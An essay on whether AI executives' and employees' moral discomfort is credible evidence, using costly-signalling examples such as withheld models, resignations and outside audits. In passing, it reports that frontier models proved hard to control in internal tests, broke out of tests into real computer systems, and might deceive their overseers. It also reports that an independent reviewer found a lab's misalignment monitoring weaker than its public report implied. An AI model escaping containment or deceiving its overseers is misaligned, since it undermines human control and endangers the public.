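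Observers can learn something from how a person decides, but only while he isn't managing what they see. Leaders can easily control that impression. A president who made up his mind in five minutes can wait three days to announce the decision, and his staff can tell reporters he spent long nights on it.

### Why cost matters

A display that is easy to copy stops being informative once people gain by copying it. The standard solution in economics and biology is to look for a costly signal, an act that is much harder for those who lack the trait. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) made the idea famous. An employer cannot see how able applicants are, but if less able people find a degree much harder to get, he can infer something about applicants' ability from it, even if the course taught nothing useful.

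A sacrifice can separate real discomfort from performed discomfort only if it is larger for the people who would be faking. Suppose two officials can each sign a shady contract worth 10 to them. Signing would trouble the reluctant official as much as losing 7, so by refusing he gives up only 3 on balance. The other official would not be troubled, so he gives up the full 10. If the public rewards refusal with admiration worth 5, only the reluctant official will refuse. If the admiration is worth 12, both will, and the public can no longer tell them apart by their refusal.

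Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of 1,000 leaders are really reluctant. At first, 80 per cent of the reluctant leaders and 20 per cent of the rest show discomfort. Then leaders learn that the public rewards such displays, and 70 per cent of the rest copy them. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the reluctant leaders and 5 per cent of the rest take an action that requires a sacrifice.

| What the public sees | Reluctant leaders (of 500) | Other leaders (of 500) | Chance that such a leader is reluctant |
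|---|---|---|---|
| A display, before it is rewarded | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| A display, after others copy it | 400 | 350 | 53% |
| The costly act | 200 | 25 | 89% |
| No costly act | 300 | 475 | 39% |

The public started with even odds, so a display that once raised the chance to 80 per cent now raises it only to 53 per cent. The reluctant leaders are behaving exactly as before, but their displays have lost most of their value as evidence because other people imitate them.

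Once the public knows about the costly act, displays of discomfort hardly matter. Suppose that within each group, leaders who perform the costly act are no more likely than others to show discomfort. A leader who does both then has a 90 per cent chance of being reluctant, compared with 89 per cent for the act alone. One who shows discomfort but avoids the act has a 42 per cent chance, lower than if the public knew nothing about him.

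The absence of the act is weaker evidence than its presence. Most of the reluctant leaders in the example never do it, perhaps because they never get the chance, so a public that rejected everyone who had not done it would lose 300 of the 500 reluctant leaders it wanted. Rewarding such acts can also make them weaker evidence. If the public rewarded this one so generously that 30 per cent of the other leaders did it too, it would raise the chance that a leader is reluctant to only 57 per cent.

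### Acts that are hard to fake

At least four kinds of conduct usually cost an unscrupulous leader more than a scrupulous one, though each can still mislead.

**Refusing an advantage.** A leader who turns down a large advantage because it would harm other people has given something up for his scruples. Oppenheimer's conduct in 1949 is better evidence about him than anything he wrote about sin. He chaired a government committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds, and his opponents used this against him in the hearing that ended his security clearance in 1954. But he may not have foreseen that consequence, and the committee also had technical doubts about the weapon. Ulam, half joking, gave Voices of the Manhattan Project a less flattering explanation, that revolutionaries often don't like the revolutions that come after theirs. A leader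 may also refuse one advantage to gain a larger one. Augustus turned down one office after another and ended up with more power than any of them would have given him.

A leader who expects to behave well should lose little by **giving others the power to stop him**, while one who doesn't should lose a lot. Augustus boasted that he had five times asked the Senate for a colleague to share one of his most important powers, but the colleagues were his son-in-law Agrippa and later his stepson Tiberius, who both owed him a great deal. A leader who gives a veto to somebody he can dismiss has given away very little. It helps to ask who appointed the people with the veto, whether the leader can remove them, and whether they have ever told him no. Even an independent check may appeal to an unscrupulous leader if he mainly wants somebody to share the blame.

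A leader who discloses damaging facts that people would not otherwise have learned gives them a way to hold him to account. But leaders often confess to a small thing to hide a large one. In March 1973, during the Watergate scandal, President Nixon and his aides discussed releasing a limited account of what had happened, which his adviser John Ehrlichman called a "modified limited hangout". Disclosure is also less convincing when a newspaper is about to print the story anyway. It helps if outsiders can examine the remaining documents.

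**Stopping when the stated reason lapses.** This comes closest to the restraint Williams hoped for from reluctant people. A leader who ends an emergency measure on time gives up a power he could probably have kept. But people also give up power for reasons other than discomfort. The Roman general Sulla became dictator in 82 BC with the task of restoring the state, published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and gave up the dictatorship within about three years. Hardly anyone thinks he resigned because he had found the killings hard; he had finished with his enemies and wanted to retire.

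Leaders can also avoid this test by giving a reason so vague that it never lapses, such as the safety of the nation. Citizens can apply it properly only if the leader publicly said in advance what would count as the end of the emergency. If they wait to see whether he stops a war or a programme of torture, they will learn about his character too late to decide whether to trust him with either. Sometimes they can look at smaller cases first. A mayor who gives up emergency powers after a flood, on the date she promised, has provided voters with useful evidence before she runs for higher office, although a flood offers much less temptation than a war.

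## Moral discomfort in the leaders of AI companies

Unlike most executives, the heads of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, often describe their own product as a danger to humanity. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since built more powerful models.

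### How far Williams's argument applies

Like Williams's politicians, these executives have aims that many people think worthy. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to about 95 per cent within the next three or four years. Amodei hopes AI will solve problems in biology that are too complex for people, and if he is right, delaying it would also lead to deaths.

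An AI executive who approves a new model mostly imposes a risk. Unlike a minister who lies to a town and knows whom he is wronging, the executive can't say who will suffer if things go wrong, and most releases may do no great harm. Philosophers disagree about when imposing a risk wrongs people whom it never hurts. A man who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger wrongs him even if the gun doesn't fire, while one who drives carefully past the stranger's house does not. Training a frontier model falls somewhere between these cases, depending on how large the risk is, who benefits, and whether the people at risk agreed to it.

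The executives estimate the risk themselves. In a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei put the chance of civilisational collapse at 10 to 25 per cent and argued that Anthropic lowers it more than it raises it. Suppose the chance would be 16 per cent without Anthropic. If the company's safety work lowers it to 15, people are better off on average. If the company makes its rivals hurry and raises it to 17, it adds one percentage point to the risk faced by about eight billion people. These cases are only two points apart, while Amodei's range is 15 points wide. Hare warned that people distort such calculations to suit themselves, and an executive with a fortune in the company has a strong motive to do so.

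Those eight billion people did not agree to it either. A minister usually answers to voters, however imperfectly. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) writes of the race to build machines that could replace people that "No one voted for this", and he doubts that people would vote for it if asked.

The executives usually claim that they have to build AI because others will build it anyway. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei describing AI as "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain at all. This kind of necessity differs from the kind in Williams's examples because it can apply to each company individually without applying to all of them together. Suppose three companies would each stop if the other two did. Each can truthfully say that its rivals will carry on, but they will do so only because it is carrying on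 itself.

This kind of necessity may also never end, since there is nearly always another rival. A reluctant executive and an eager one can make the same argument about competitors, but they should behave differently. The reluctant one would try to remove the necessity, for instance by seeking rules that bind his company as well as its rivals. He would also commit in advance to stopping under certain conditions.

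### What they have said

Amodei has talked about his discomfort more than the others have. In November 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). He also wanted more regulation, so that the heads of technology companies would decide less (Rogelberg, 2025). *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he was still uneasy the following September, when he suggested joint governance rather than leaving AI to government alone.

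Discomfort with so few people making the decisions is closer to Plato's unwillingness to hold power than to Williams's reluctance, because a person can feel it and still find every decision easy.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI's dangers, Amodei (2026) imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and thinks it could be only one or two years away. He expects humanity to go through a "rite of passage" that is "both turbulent and inevitable". He warns against thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and wants rules that impose as little burden as possible until there is stronger evidence of danger. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk* highlights his statement that AI companies are themselves the next tier of risk, an admission he called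 awkward for someone in his job.

Amodei's use of the word "inevitable" is worrying because he has so much power. He applies it to humanity's passage through the danger, not to any particular decision by Anthropic, but people who think an outcome is coming anyway can easily stop asking whether they need to help bring it about.

Amodei doesn't present himself as anguished, and he sounds more like Hampshire's experienced politician than Walzer's guilty one. In the Bloomberg interview he said he had never slept all that well, but that people whose decisions affect many others have to stay calm, as a surgeon does. He called swinging between complacency and panic a mark of immature decision-making.

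By September 2026, Dario Amodei's public warnings had become blunter. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that the industry had lied about the risks for too long, and "We need to slow down." On 25 November, after Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought superintelligent AI should eventually take over some decisions, he called it absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

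Altman's warnings go back further, to February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, when he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he joked that AI would most likely end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In a November 2023 interview, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct and expected "the best world ever". In a September 2024 essay, he did not mention extinction and named only disruption to jobs as a downside.

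He still gives some warnings. Tom's Guide quotes him telling the US Congress that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI predicted that AI would be designing its own successors by March 2028, treated this as a goal, and raised the idea of an international body that could slow development if necessary.

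Hassabis told Time magazine in early 2023 that some people in his field were like experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the same month he registered a company, xAI, to compete in building them.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that these companies use. He told a New Yorker writer in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, because "All it's doing is processing data." Huang may simply disagree about the facts, even though his answer makes him look like the kind of person Williams wanted to keep out of power. A minister who sincerely thinks the hospital is safe isn't lying when he says so, and we can't tell from his clear conscience how he feels about lying. We could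 fairly criticise Huang for believing something so convenient without looking hard at the evidence, but that would be a different fault.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

Altman's early blog post is good evidence that he was sincere when he wrote it, because he had no AI company to promote. Consistency is also some evidence of sincerity. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi criticized Amodei's essay but found it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, and he thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading it.

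Lovely argued in 2024 that if frightening people about extinction were good for the technology business, the heads of the largest technology companies would be doing it. Most of them play the danger down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta once called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it overhyped. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records Sundar Pichai of Google saying that the biggest risk could be missing out.

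This is a strong reply to people who think the whole industry invented the danger, but a weaker defence of any one company. Microsoft and Amazon have large businesses that a panic about AI could hurt, whereas Anthropic built its brand on safety, and customers may choose it for that reason. Lovely himself thinks OpenAI gained more than anyone from the hype.

Critics accuse the companies of using their warnings as marketing, since telling people that a product might end the world also tells them that it is extraordinarily powerful. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, told the news agency AFP that talk of a slowdown in June 2026 looked like "pre-IPO marketing", meaning publicity before the companies sold shares to the public. Amodei has replied that calling his warnings of job losses cheap marketing "is itself cheap marketing". In *Inside Anthropic* (2026), he complains that social media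 users share three-second clips of his warnings and leave out the remedies he proposes.

The other charge is that the warnings are a bid for rules that would hurt competitors. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) points out that Anthropic can afford the regulation it is asking for. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's top AI adviser, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have said similar things, and Nvidia accused Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture" against models that anyone can download. Amodei answers that Anthropic has supported policies that slow frontier companies down and give smaller rivals an advantage. Outsiders can partly check this by looking at which developers are exempt from the bills Anthropic supports, but they can't check his motives this way, since a rule can benefit both the public and Anthropic.

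The timing of the warnings has also made people suspicious, but reports disagree about whether the warnings have become stronger or softer. In June 2026, AFP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were sharpening their warnings as they prepared to sell shares. In August, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported that both Amodei and Altman had softened their warnings about job losses as their share offerings approached. Amodei had once predicted that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but now called AI a multiplier of output.

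Critics who treat both louder and softer warnings as proof of cynicism aren't testing anything, but the two reports are about different warnings. A company that says its models may soon design their successors makes investors think of enormous growth, while one that says its models will put customers' employees out of work mostly makes enemies. A cynical executive would emphasize the first warning and soften the second. An honest one might do the same because the evidence had changed or because people had misunderstood him. The changes fit the marketing theory only slightly better than they fit sincerity.

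Sincere concern may also change nothing. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* is part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. It accepts that many people see Anthropic as a leader on safety, but objects that they are judging the company by comparison with its competitors, and that Anthropic changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it can't meet them. Critics of "shooting and crying" made a similar complaint about soldiers whose tears they believed were sincere.

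This is the most serious of the three objections for anyone who accepts the reluctance criterion, because an executive can answer it only by showing that his concern has led him to do something he would not otherwise have done. Proving his sincerity isn't enough, since most of the distressed men in Milgram's experiment were sincere too.

In an August 2026 post that Ma describes, Amodei suggested his own way of earning trust. He thought the public distrusted companies and governments in general, and that an advertisement promising that AI would cure cancer would make this worse. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Until they did, he thought they should be honest about the risks.

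This is sensible advice about public opinion, but it doesn't answer the critics who think concern changes nothing. A cure for cancer would show that Anthropic is competent and that its models do good, but not that the company stops when it should. It might even tempt people to excuse the company when it doesn't stop. In 2025 Amodei had proposed a harder standard when he said the industry needed "more people willing to go against their interest".

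### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is the best case for applying that standard. In April the company announced that it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at hacking. It gave access to selected organisations, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Amodei said in the Bloomberg interview that Mythos had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser and thousands more inside private companies. He said some companies that tried it early had called it a "super weapon" and asked Anthropic not to release it.

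The danger was real. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them.

Amodei said that holding the model back had hurt Anthropic commercially. If so, it was a costly signal. But nobody outside the company knows how large the cost was, and there are two reasons to think it was smaller than it looked. The first is publicity. An article that Low (2026) republished argues that nothing makes people want a product more than withholding it, and notes that Anthropic became the talk of an AI conference in San Francisco. The second is capacity. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that sceptics wondered whether the company lacked the computers to serve more customers.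 If it did, it lost no sales by holding the model back. Anthropic said its only motive was safety, but the sceptics' suspicion was reasonable, because the company's revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, much faster than it had planned for.

An unscrupulous company might have made the same decision out of self-interest. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and a wave of break-ins by people using its model could have ruined the company.

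Anthropic could lift the restriction whenever it wanted. On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everybody, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Whether this was a retreat depends on how well the safeguards worked. If they reliably kept dangerous requests away from the stronger model, Anthropic had ended an emergency measure because it was no longer needed, which is what a reluctant leader should do. Marcus was harsher in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, writing that the company had tacked on some guardrails and "pushed it out the door" to compete with its rivals.

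Other people stopped the release within days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that an urgent report from Amazon set off a scramble in the White House, and the government forced the model offline on a Friday night. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, lists the reported reasons as a warning from Amazon's chief executive, fears about cybersecurity and concern about unauthorised access from China. Two weeks later, the newsletter AInauten reported that Fable 5 and its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5, were still unavailable, with no return date. Anthropic later resumed sales and by November had released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2.

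Amazon's warning deserves some weight because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose money by giving it. However, Amazon also competes with Anthropic, and the Trump administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months, so we can't conclude from the shutdown that the safeguards had failed. But if they had, Anthropic didn't notice despite its caution.

The episode is moderate evidence that Anthropic's leaders are somewhat reluctant. They delayed a valuable product for two months and built safeguards before selling it widely, which an entirely careless company would not have done. It is much weaker evidence that their reluctance would last a year if a competitor had an equally strong model.

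### Decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had done something similar seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Marcus calls the Mythos announcement the same routine by some of the same people. Amodei and two other future founders of Anthropic co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement.

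OpenAI gave up very little by this decision, because it had no product to sell at the time, and it gained a great deal of attention. Like Anthropic's decision, it bound nobody. Critics count it against OpenAI that GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but a person who checks before acting will often find no danger. OpenAI did say what it was worried about, look for signs of it, and stop when it found few. That habit has some value, but it hardly helps predict what OpenAI would do with billions of dollars at stake.

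Google DeepMind's founders tried to limit what others could do with their work, though the company has no equally well-known case of withholding a finished model. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they made it a condition that nobody would use their technology for military purposes. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it removed that promise in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post explaining the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

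A promise not to sell to armed forces costs little until an army offers a valuable contract, so the founders' condition was weak evidence in 2014. What happened to it later is better evidence. Google could drop the principle without anyone else's agreement. Hassabis may have had good reasons for changing his mind, since the world had become more dangerous and other companies were already working with the military. But this is again the argument that others will do it anyway, and it justified removing the limit just as keeping it was becoming expensive for Google.

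Some of Anthropic's other decisions have cost it more than the delay to Mythos. Amodei said that cutting off access to its models in China lost the company several hundred million dollars when that was a significant part of its revenue. It also fell out with the Pentagon because he refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Both decisions are better evidence of principle than any interview, but they show a willingness to lose money over who uses AI and for what, not a reluctance to build it. Amodei thinks it would be very bad for democracy if China took the lead, which gives him a reason both to cut China off and to build faster.

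Anthropic's limits on its own conduct are not very firm. The investor Dustin Moskovitz believed after early conversations that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of what AI can do. Some employees have since said that this was never an explicit commitment, and the company now advances the frontier routinely. AFP reports that in February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety guidelines to separate what it will avoid whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't give up alone. It has also proposed a worldwide pause in frontier development, on condition that no competitor uses the pause to get ahead, which few people expect to be met soon.

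Separating these commitments is at least candid, and a company that would be replaced by a less careful one has some reason not to stop alone. But if rivals are the only obstacle, its leaders should welcome laws that bind those rivals too. In 2024 California's legislature took up such a bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it, among other things by removing most of the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. The bill would not have covered Chinese companies that did no business in California, so the four companies could still have pointed to those rivals, but it would have made their usual excuse for continuing less true.

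Amodei's discomfort about how few people decide suggests another test, which is whether he has given anyone else the power to overrule him. He has partly done so, because a trust whose members may not directly own Anthropic stock elects most of the company's board. But Fortune reported in October 2026 that, under Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, a single share controlled by its seven founders would carry 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

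### Checks that do not depend on conscience

Outsiders who can examine a company's evidence don't need to know how its leaders feel. On 20 October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do so much harm, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

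METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reviewers who had read only the published report would probably have been too optimistic. The public could not have learned this from any display of discomfort. It also matters for future models, because a reassurance that rests on what models can't do gets weaker as models improve.

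Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access, since a company with more to hide would have lost more by doing so. But METR depends on companies for that access, cannot stop a release, and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Amodei has asked competitors to accept outside evaluators as well, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"* (2026).

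The government has started to press AI companies to accept outside audits. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that, according to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement applies equally to Huang, who has never worried about AI, and Amodei, who worries about it publicly. But it is voluntary, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The audits' effect will depend on whether the auditors can see unreleased models, publish findings against a company's wishes, and keep their contracts afterwards.

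## Moral discomfort among the staff of AI companies

Employees see a company's unreleased models long before most auditors do, but few can decide what happens to those models. A researcher who dislikes what her company is doing can object, refuse a task, tell someone outside the company or leave. If she does none of these things, her discomfort protects nobody, like the distress of the men in Milgram's experiment who kept giving what they believed were shocks.

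### Working from within

In his essay on politicians, Williams mostly set resignation aside because he was writing about people who originate decisions, not those who go along with them. But he did remark that "working from within", the argument that someone with scruples can do more good inside an organisation than outside it, has "kept many queasy people tied to many appalling ventures", often for a remarkably long time.

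Some employees who feel moral discomfort about their work stay because they think leaving would make things worse. They are sometimes right, but this reasoning can justify staying almost indefinitely, because an employee can nearly always think of some good she might do next year, or of a less scrupulous person who would take her job. AI executives reason in much the same way about their rivals.

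Williams also thought that nobody can decide whether to resign purely by calculating the effects. A resignation works as a protest partly because others believe the person could not bear to stay. If they think he timed it for publicity, they will take the protest less seriously. Outsiders also find it hard to tell commitment from careerism, as they do with career politicians. An AI researcher who stays may sincerely believe she is making a dangerous technology safer, but she also has interesting work, clever colleagues and stock that could make her rich.

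### How many people are uneasy

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to them, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

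OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic has a point about internal models, because a model that escapes from a test can do damage before anyone releases it. Employees who object only to releasing a model may therefore miss the riskier decision, which could be to train it or to use it inside the company.

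Two dozen anonymous sources are enough to show that these debates are happening, but not how many employees are on each side. Uneasy employees also have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

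Most of them risked little by signing. Amodei signed too, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The signers asked for a way for everyone to slow down later, without asking their own employers to slow down now. Signatures from Meta are somewhat better evidence of conviction, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed this kind of approach the same day.

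In June 2024, an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* attracted only 13 signatures, from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signers wanted AI companies to let staff criticise them over risks, to provide an anonymous way to report concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The number of signatures on such letters probably depends on how safe people feel signing as well as how worried they are.

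A survey with a known sample would be better evidence than either letter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is the closest large one. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. But the sample included many academics, and they were asked what they expected, not whether their own work troubled them. A useful survey of company staff would also ask whether they had ever objected to a decision and what happened next.

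### One researcher who left and one who stayed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

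Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe, but he believed it was trying its best, and he stayed at the company.

The two men agree about the danger, but because they had different jobs, the same discomfort can be a good reason for one to leave and the other to stay. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by staying he would have added to the danger. Hubinger's work is meant to make models safer, and if he left, Anthropic might build the same models with less protection. The two kinds of work aren't fully separate, though, since good safety research can also help a company release a powerful model sooner and recruit people who would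 otherwise have scruples about joining.

Coxon told Axios that he gave up stock by leaving two months before it would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. People questioned his motives anyway. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's prediction but complains that people lied about how long he had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Critics also noticed that the Wall Street Journal had quoted him in an exclusive story 18 minutes before his first post. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, thinks this was an ordinary press arrangement that anyone leaving with a message would make. That is probably right, but people like Coxon still face the difficulty that Williams described. Careful planning will make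 people suspect that a resignation was staged, but without it hardly anyone may hear about the resignation.

According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The blogger paddo estimates that the posts of two earlier leavers reached far fewer: about 6 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Paddo attributes the difference to Hubinger and other current employees, who publicly confirmed what Coxon had written. It probably also helped that both companies had admitted that summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. Still, it is much harder to dismiss a former employee as disgruntled when people still doing the work agree with him.

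Politicians responded quickly. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the resignation united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The speaker of the New York City Council urged AI whistleblowers to testify and invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The resignation did not prompt all of this activity. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development after Coxon resigned, but paddo points out that Sanders was already drafting the bill.

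### What departures do to the people who remain

If the most reluctant employees are the most likely to leave, a company's staff will become less reluctant on average even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom are very reluctant to take risks with other people's lives. Suppose also that each year 30 per cent of the very reluctant employees leave, compared with 10 per cent of the rest, and the company hires nobody. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen group of ten employees includes at least two very reluctant ones.

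| Time | Very reluctant | Others | Very reluctant share | Chance of at least two in a group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 800 | 20% | 62% |
| After one year | 140 | 720 | 16% | 50% |
| After two years | 98 | 648 | 13% | 39% |
| After three years | 69 | 583 | 11% | 28% |

The last column matters because, as Williams argued, a group's shared dispositions affect which hesitations its members can usefully mention. Someone with one sympathetic colleague in a meeting is more likely to speak than someone with none. In this example, the share of very reluctant employees falls by about half over three years, and so does the chance that a meeting includes two of them.

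Hiring slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If the company replaces everyone who leaves, and 20 per cent of the new employees are very reluctant, their share of the staff still falls to 13 per cent after three years and eventually settles at about 8 per cent. In reality the new employees might be less reluctant than the old ones, because people with strong scruples may not apply.

Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. William Saunders, who spent three years there working on how to control future AI systems, describes a discussion about a new policy for measuring dangerous abilities. In the first draft, OpenAI did not say whether it would release a model it had rated "Critical", the highest risk category, which covered dangers such as weapons that could kill millions. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether they might sometimes want to. Saunders and several colleagues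 argued for a commitment not to release models in the top two categories unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI agreed to one.

This is a clear case of reluctant employees changing a decision. But Saunders later resigned, and he writes that many, perhaps all, of the colleagues who had argued for the commitment have also left. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the policy to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The employees who won the commitment might not have been able to prevent this revision even if more of them had stayed.

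People who leave one AI company often join another. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI. Such moves can bring reluctant people together, where they can share their doubts and perhaps act on them. But they also leave fewer reluctant people at other companies, and the public is at risk from whichever company is least careful with a powerful model.

### Deciding when to go

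Whether an employee should stay depends partly on what the company would do without her. It can replace a junior engineer within weeks, so whether she stays will make little difference. A senior safety researcher is harder to replace and more likely to be present when executives make decisions. She has a strong case for staying if the executives listen to her. If they ignore her, she mainly lends them her reputation, and she might do more good by telling the public what she can.

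Staff have much more power when they act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned within days. The employees used this power to restore a chief executive, not to delay a model, and many stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. But the episode showed that an AI company cannot easily defy nearly all of its staff.

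Someone acting alone needs a limit on how long the "working from within" argument can justify staying. Saunders used to imagine himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He hoped he would have resigned, as Joseph Rotblat did, once it became clear that Germany would not get the bomb. He also distrusted his own judgement, since people around him might influence or deceive him without his noticing. He therefore recommends that anyone in a race to build something dangerous write down the conditions under which they would stop. He thinks the safest default is to leave if people withhold information from you and nobody corrects bad decisions.

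Someone could apply this to herself before joining an AI company. She could write down that she will leave if, for example, the company releases a model over its safety team's objections, and give the note to a friend who doesn't work in AI or own stock in the company. She might still change her mind for good reasons, but she would have to explain them to her friend.

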